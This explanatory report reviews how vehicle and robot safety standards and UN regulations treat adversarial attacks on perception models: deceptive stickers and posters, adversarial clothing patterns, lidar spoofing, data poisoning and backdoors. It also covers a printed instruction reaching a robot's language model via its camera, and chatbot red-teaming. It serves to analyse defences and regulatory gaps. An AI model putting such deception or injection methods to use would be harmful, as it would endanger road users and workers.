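Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure to situations in which it matters (1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (1 to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard in level D, the strictest, and a total of 7 puts it in level A. A robotaxi that can't brake in city traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. For level D, engineers normally aim for fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but meeting that target doesn't make the car harder to deceive.

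ISO 21448 comes closer because it deals with cases such as a camera model that misreads a sign in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, including ordinary stickers on a sign. But the standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents, so two stickers that cause the same error can fall under different standards depending on why somebody put them there.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company lists the harm an attacker could do, traces the ways to cause it, and rates how feasible each one is. The company may include a printed sign meant to deceive a model, but the standard covers the security of a car's electrical and electronic systems and has no specific test for such deception. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the reasoning of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models. Its checks on training data could catch some poisoned examples, but they mainly address gaps and mistakes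 in the data.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics to consider and requires independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark.

### The UN's cybersecurity regulation

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding cybersecurity rule for road vehicles. It falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the agreement.

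UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) first requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on risks that the manufacturer rated high. A manufacturer that rates deceptive signs as a low risk may therefore never have to demonstrate its protection against them.

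An annex to the regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider. They include false satellite-positioning messages and tampering with what a sensor measures (the annex's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor). The list omits printed patterns, lidar spoofing and poisoned training data. A poisoned model might fall under two entries, one for software manipulated before an update and one for supplied parts or software engineered to enable an attack. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask about adversarial signs. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a poster beside the road doesn't alter any of those components.

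The protections listed in the annex are better suited to stopping intruders than to stopping objects that mislead sensors. For physical tampering with sensors, the annex requires measures against unauthorized access, which would probably not detect a light-bending film on the outside of a lidar. Elsewhere it suggests comparing data from different sources, which is the principle behind cross-checking sensors.

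### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved two parallel texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China.

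Neither text by itself was binding on robotaxi companies in December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other text needs national legislation or rulemaking. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, says in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to start that process but may decline in writing.

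Both texts rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts with a single performance threshold that every vehicle would have to meet. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and must support its case with simulation, track tests and road tests. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

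That benchmark could be quite demanding for adversarial patterns. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few odd stickers on it, so a car that drives past falls short of the benchmark. A careful driver may also miss a sign covered by a bag. But a company could also apply the benchmark to its average crash rate, which one rare kind of error would barely change. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, draft guidance describes the human driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The UN forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

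The rules are written on the assumption that cars don't learn while driving. An attacker can't poison such a car's model on the road, but could still stage scenes for a company's cars to record, and the company might then train its next model on them.

Regulators have begun to consider attacks on models more directly. A UN group on AI in vehicles has drafted a catalogue of 23 risks, including data poisoning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France asked the group in June 2026 to keep "adversarial input manipulation" in the list. This suggests that others had wanted to remove it. The group is writing a reference document rather than a regulation, and it is due in June 2027.

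In October, Japan told the UN group responsible for the driving rules that the decisions of end-to-end models are hard to inspect and reproduce, which complicates accident investigations. Investigators might be unable to tell whether a sticker caused a crash or merely was there. Japan proposed identifying the problems before drafting any amendments.

National rules are at different stages:

| Place | Position in December 2026 |
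|---|---|
| EU | Applies Regulation 155 to new vehicles and has approved fully automated vehicles under its own rules since 2022. Sandhu and colleagues expect it to add Regulation 185 soon. |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a driving system before use. Some states, including California, require permits. |
| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "careful and competent" driver standard. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. |
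| China | A mandatory cybersecurity standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China has also drawn up national rules based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. |

China's representative described those national rules at a UN meeting in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance. The guidance has 15 possible chapters, on topics ranging from safety cases to roadworks. None is devoted to cybersecurity, on which NHTSA issued separate non-binding advice in 2022. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes US policy as moving generally toward regulatory relief for manufacturers.

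### Warehouse robots

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many robots that carry goods. The system that detects people must reach performance level d, meaning fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testers also place two cylinders in the robot's path, a thin upright one roughly the size of a leg and a thicker one lying down. This is a good test for a laser scanner, but a camera model that passed it could still miss a worker wearing a T-shirt printed with an adversarial pattern.

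The American R15.08 standards cover mobile robots more broadly, including those with arms. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers, part 2 (2023) is for the companies that install the robots, and a further part is meant for the businesses that use them. The standards matter because a safe robot can become dangerous when an installer adds an arm or an overhanging load. They mainly address accidents, so a warehouse also needs a security standard.

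IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, can fill part of that gap. It grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from someone who causes trouble by accident (level 1) to a well-funded, highly motivated specialist (level 4). Operators who follow it also divide their network into zones and control the traffic between them. Proper zoning could have protected the transport robot whose safety controller shared a network with everything else, but it would not stop a printed instruction that reaches a robot's language model through the camera.

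The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It will require safety-related control systems to withstand, where the risk justifies it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Of the safety documents above, it states most clearly that a machine has to remain safe under attack. The wording could plausibly cover a pattern designed to deceive the machine as well as an intrusion, though nobody yet knows how assessors will interpret "foreseeable". A safety component that uses self-evolving machine learning will also need an outside assessment.

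The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts but excludes vehicles that already fall under vehicle-approval law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most other duties, including secure design, start in December 2027. The EU's AI Act names both data poisoning and adversarial examples in its requirements for high-risk systems, but those requirements will apply to approved road vehicles only through future changes to vehicle law. The EU has also been revising the timetable for high-risk systems.

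The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) argues that before deploying a robot, developers should test whether realistic attacks can push it outside its task or safety limits. VicOne, which sells such tests, sponsored the article, but the gap it describes is real, because a robot can satisfy ISO 3691-4 without anyone having tested it with deceptive inputs.

### One claim from a safety case

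Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that a single altered sign does not cause a collision. It divides the claim into smaller ones until it has evidence for each. For a car with cameras, lidar, radar and a detailed map, the argument might run as follows:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car still obeys the real sign. | The map records the sign, and most published patterns failed on commercial cars. | The map may be out of date, and nobody had designed those patterns for the cars' braking distance or memory. |
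| If it misses the sign, it brakes for crossing traffic. | Lidar and radar don't need to read the sign, and a separate check can reject a dangerous path. | A building may hide the other car until too late, and published guarantees exclude people who step into the road. |
| A false sign causes only a gentle stop. | The car can compare the sign with its map. | Posters registered as real signs on two commercial cars, and a driver behind may not react in time. |
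| The company soon finds the altered sign. | Cars can log differences between the map and the camera images. | Companies have not published how quickly they act on such differences. |

The safety case depends mostly on the second claim, because it holds even if the attack on the sign fully succeeds. This claim is also the easiest to overestimate. Suppose the car misses the sign on 5% of approaches, something is crossing on 10% of those, and the car fails to brake for it 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in 20,000 approaches. But an attacker can choose a junction where something is nearly always crossing, which raises the risk to about one in 2,000. If the junction also has a blind corner, the car will fail to brake more than 1% of the time.

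The word "single" means the claim doesn't cover an altered sign combined with a mirror that hides the crossing car. The company would need a separate argument for that combination.

Existing benchmarks don't fill these gaps. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that most were built for standard image tasks, so a good score is only weak evidence for the first claim and hardly any for the second. More convincing evidence would come from a skilled team attacking a complete car on a test track, with access to its software and enough time to redesign the sign after each failed attempt. Engineers would have to count collisions and missed stops rather than misread frames.

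### What 271 million miles can show

Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 841 crashes, according to company figures in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Fortune reported the same percentage in November. The company's figures work out to about 185 crashes (0.7 per million miles), where human drivers would have had about 1,026 (3.8 per million miles).

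Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the difference between Waymo and human drivers was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises caution about the method. An independent study found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The studies cover different distances and may count different crashes, so they needn't agree exactly. Both suggest that Waymo's cars are considerably safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic.

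To see what such mileage shows about an attack, suppose none of those crashes involved an altered sign. If each mile carries the same small chance $p$ of such a crash, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If crashes of this kind happen at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without such a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$, a result called the rule of three. For 271 million miles, the limit is about 1.1 crashes per 100 million miles.

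That limit applies only to miles like those already driven. The chance $p$ is really the product of two others, the chance of meeting an altered sign in a given mile and the chance of crashing because of it:

$$p = P(\text{sign}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{sign}).$$

If the cars met a deceptive sign once every 10 million miles, or 27 times in total, the record shows only that the chance of a crash per encounter is below about 3/27, or 11%. If an attacker puts such a sign on a street that robotaxis use 100 times a day, the record can't rule out 11 crashes a day. Nobody expects that many, but that expectation is based on the car's design and on tests, not on mileage. If the cars never met a deceptive sign, their mileage sets no limit on the risk from one.

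A company would need about 3,000 encounters with adversarial signs without a crash to show that the risk of a crash is below one in 1,000 per encounter. The result would apply only to the signs it tested, and an attacker could make a different one.

Software updates weaken the statistics further, because much of the mileage comes from older versions. If the current version has driven 5 million miles without such a crash, those miles support only an upper limit of 0.6 crashes per million miles, over 50 times the limit from the whole record.

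### Reports, recalls and updates

Regulators can't estimate how often attacks happen unless somebody records them. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to continue this for three years with simpler reports. Companies don't have to report a car that is trapped between cones for an hour without crashing. Because the reporting system is designed to record crashes rather than their causes, a crash caused by a deceptive sign could look like any other failure to stop.

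UN Regulation 185 will make cybersecurity incidents a separate reportable category, alongside collisions and emergency manoeuvres. It is doubtful whether an adversarial poster would count as one. Draft guidance from July 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes a reportable incident in terms of a threat to one of the car's safety-relevant control units. A poster does not threaten a control unit, so a company could reasonably record the resulting crash only as a collision. Regulation 155 requires a report at least once a year that includes new cyberattacks, but it is similarly unclear whether a poster counts as a cyberattack.

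Near misses could reveal an attack sooner. The European Commission tested simple warning measures on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitoring of this kind might show that several cars had braked hard at the same junction, which would be a good reason to inspect the signs there.

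A recall can force a company to act on a dangerous weakness it knows about. In June 2026 a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). No attacker caused that error, but one could have arranged a similar scene. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over security alone, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. US regulators could presumably treat a proven weakness to printed signs in the same way.

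A robotaxi company can usually correct its software remotely. UN Regulation 156 covers such updates, which are meant to keep vehicles compliant, secure and safe, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. But retraining can introduce new errors, as it did when Chen's group trained OpenPilot to resist attacks. A company therefore has to repeat its safety tests before it sends out a correction, and a deceptive sign may remain in the street during those tests.

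In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how manufacturers manage training data, testing and model changes, instead of approving each new model. This would allow faster corrections, and an audit of the data could expose weak controls against poisoning. But good records don't prove that a model is free of backdoors, so regulators would still need to run some tests on the model itself.

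### How chatbot companies do it

Developers of language models rely less on approval than makers of vehicles and warehouse robots do, and more on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave before release. The developers then correct what they can and publish many of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would require stronger protection.

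Contests in which people attack language models test directly for deliberate attempts to deceive a system, which most transport standards leave out. The contest organized by Dziemian's group, for example, measured how often attacks succeeded against each model. Waymo and Zoox describe how they test rare scenes, but have not published comparable rates for attempts to deceive their cars.

Chatbot companies have more control over how they judge test results. They largely choose their own tests and decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and in most countries they don't need an authority's approval first. Their safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some duties are now law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents. The EU requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models.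 Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

A safety case is also harder to write for a general chatbot than for a robotaxi, because the chatbot answers questions on almost anything, while a robotaxi company can limit its claims to certain roads, speeds and weather. The safety-case method used in transport is easier to apply to an agent with one narrow job.

### A feasible attack is not a failure rate

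The main advantage of the transport approach is that it makes somebody responsible for a specific claim. A safety case requires a company to write down its assumptions, which an auditor can question, and a regulator can withdraw an approval or order a recall if they prove false. A safety case also covers the whole machine, unlike many published studies of attacks on camera models. The approach is still developing. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new UN rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

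Safety engineers usually multiply harm by frequency, but an attacker can choose how often an attack happens. If a company treated an altered sign as a very rare driving situation under ISO 26262, the hazard's exposure rating would fall from 4 to 1. The sum of its severity, exposure and controllability ratings would then drop from 10 to 7, and the hazard would move from level D to level A, even though an attacker could produce the situation every day.

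Failure rates for warehouse robots have the same limitation. If 1,000 robots each run 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 6 million hours, and performance level d allows up to six dangerous failures of the detection system in that time. These would normally happen at different times. Researchers have shown that an intruder could disable the protective stops on the MiR100, and a similar attack on the whole fleet might cause dangerous failures in all 1,000 robots at about the same time.

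The security standards avoid part of this mistake because they rate an attack by what it requires, not by how often it has happened. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 adds points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. A total of 25 or more means very low feasibility, and 13 or less means high. Suppose a team of experts (8 points) needs up to six months (17), strictly confidential knowledge of the car (11) and special equipment (4) to design a deceptive sign that anyone can put up in a public street (0). The total is 40, so the company may reasonably give the attack a low priority.

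If somebody publishes a working pattern, anyone with a printer can use it the same day. Every item in the rating falls to zero, and the rating goes from very low to high although the car has not changed. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments up to date, but for a fleet with identical software, even a quick reassessment may come after the first crash.

A company can reduce this problem by assuming in its safety case that the deceptive sign is already in place and asking whether the car would still avoid a collision. It could then use estimates of how feasible each attack is to decide which to test first, but it would not count a low estimate as evidence that the car is safe.
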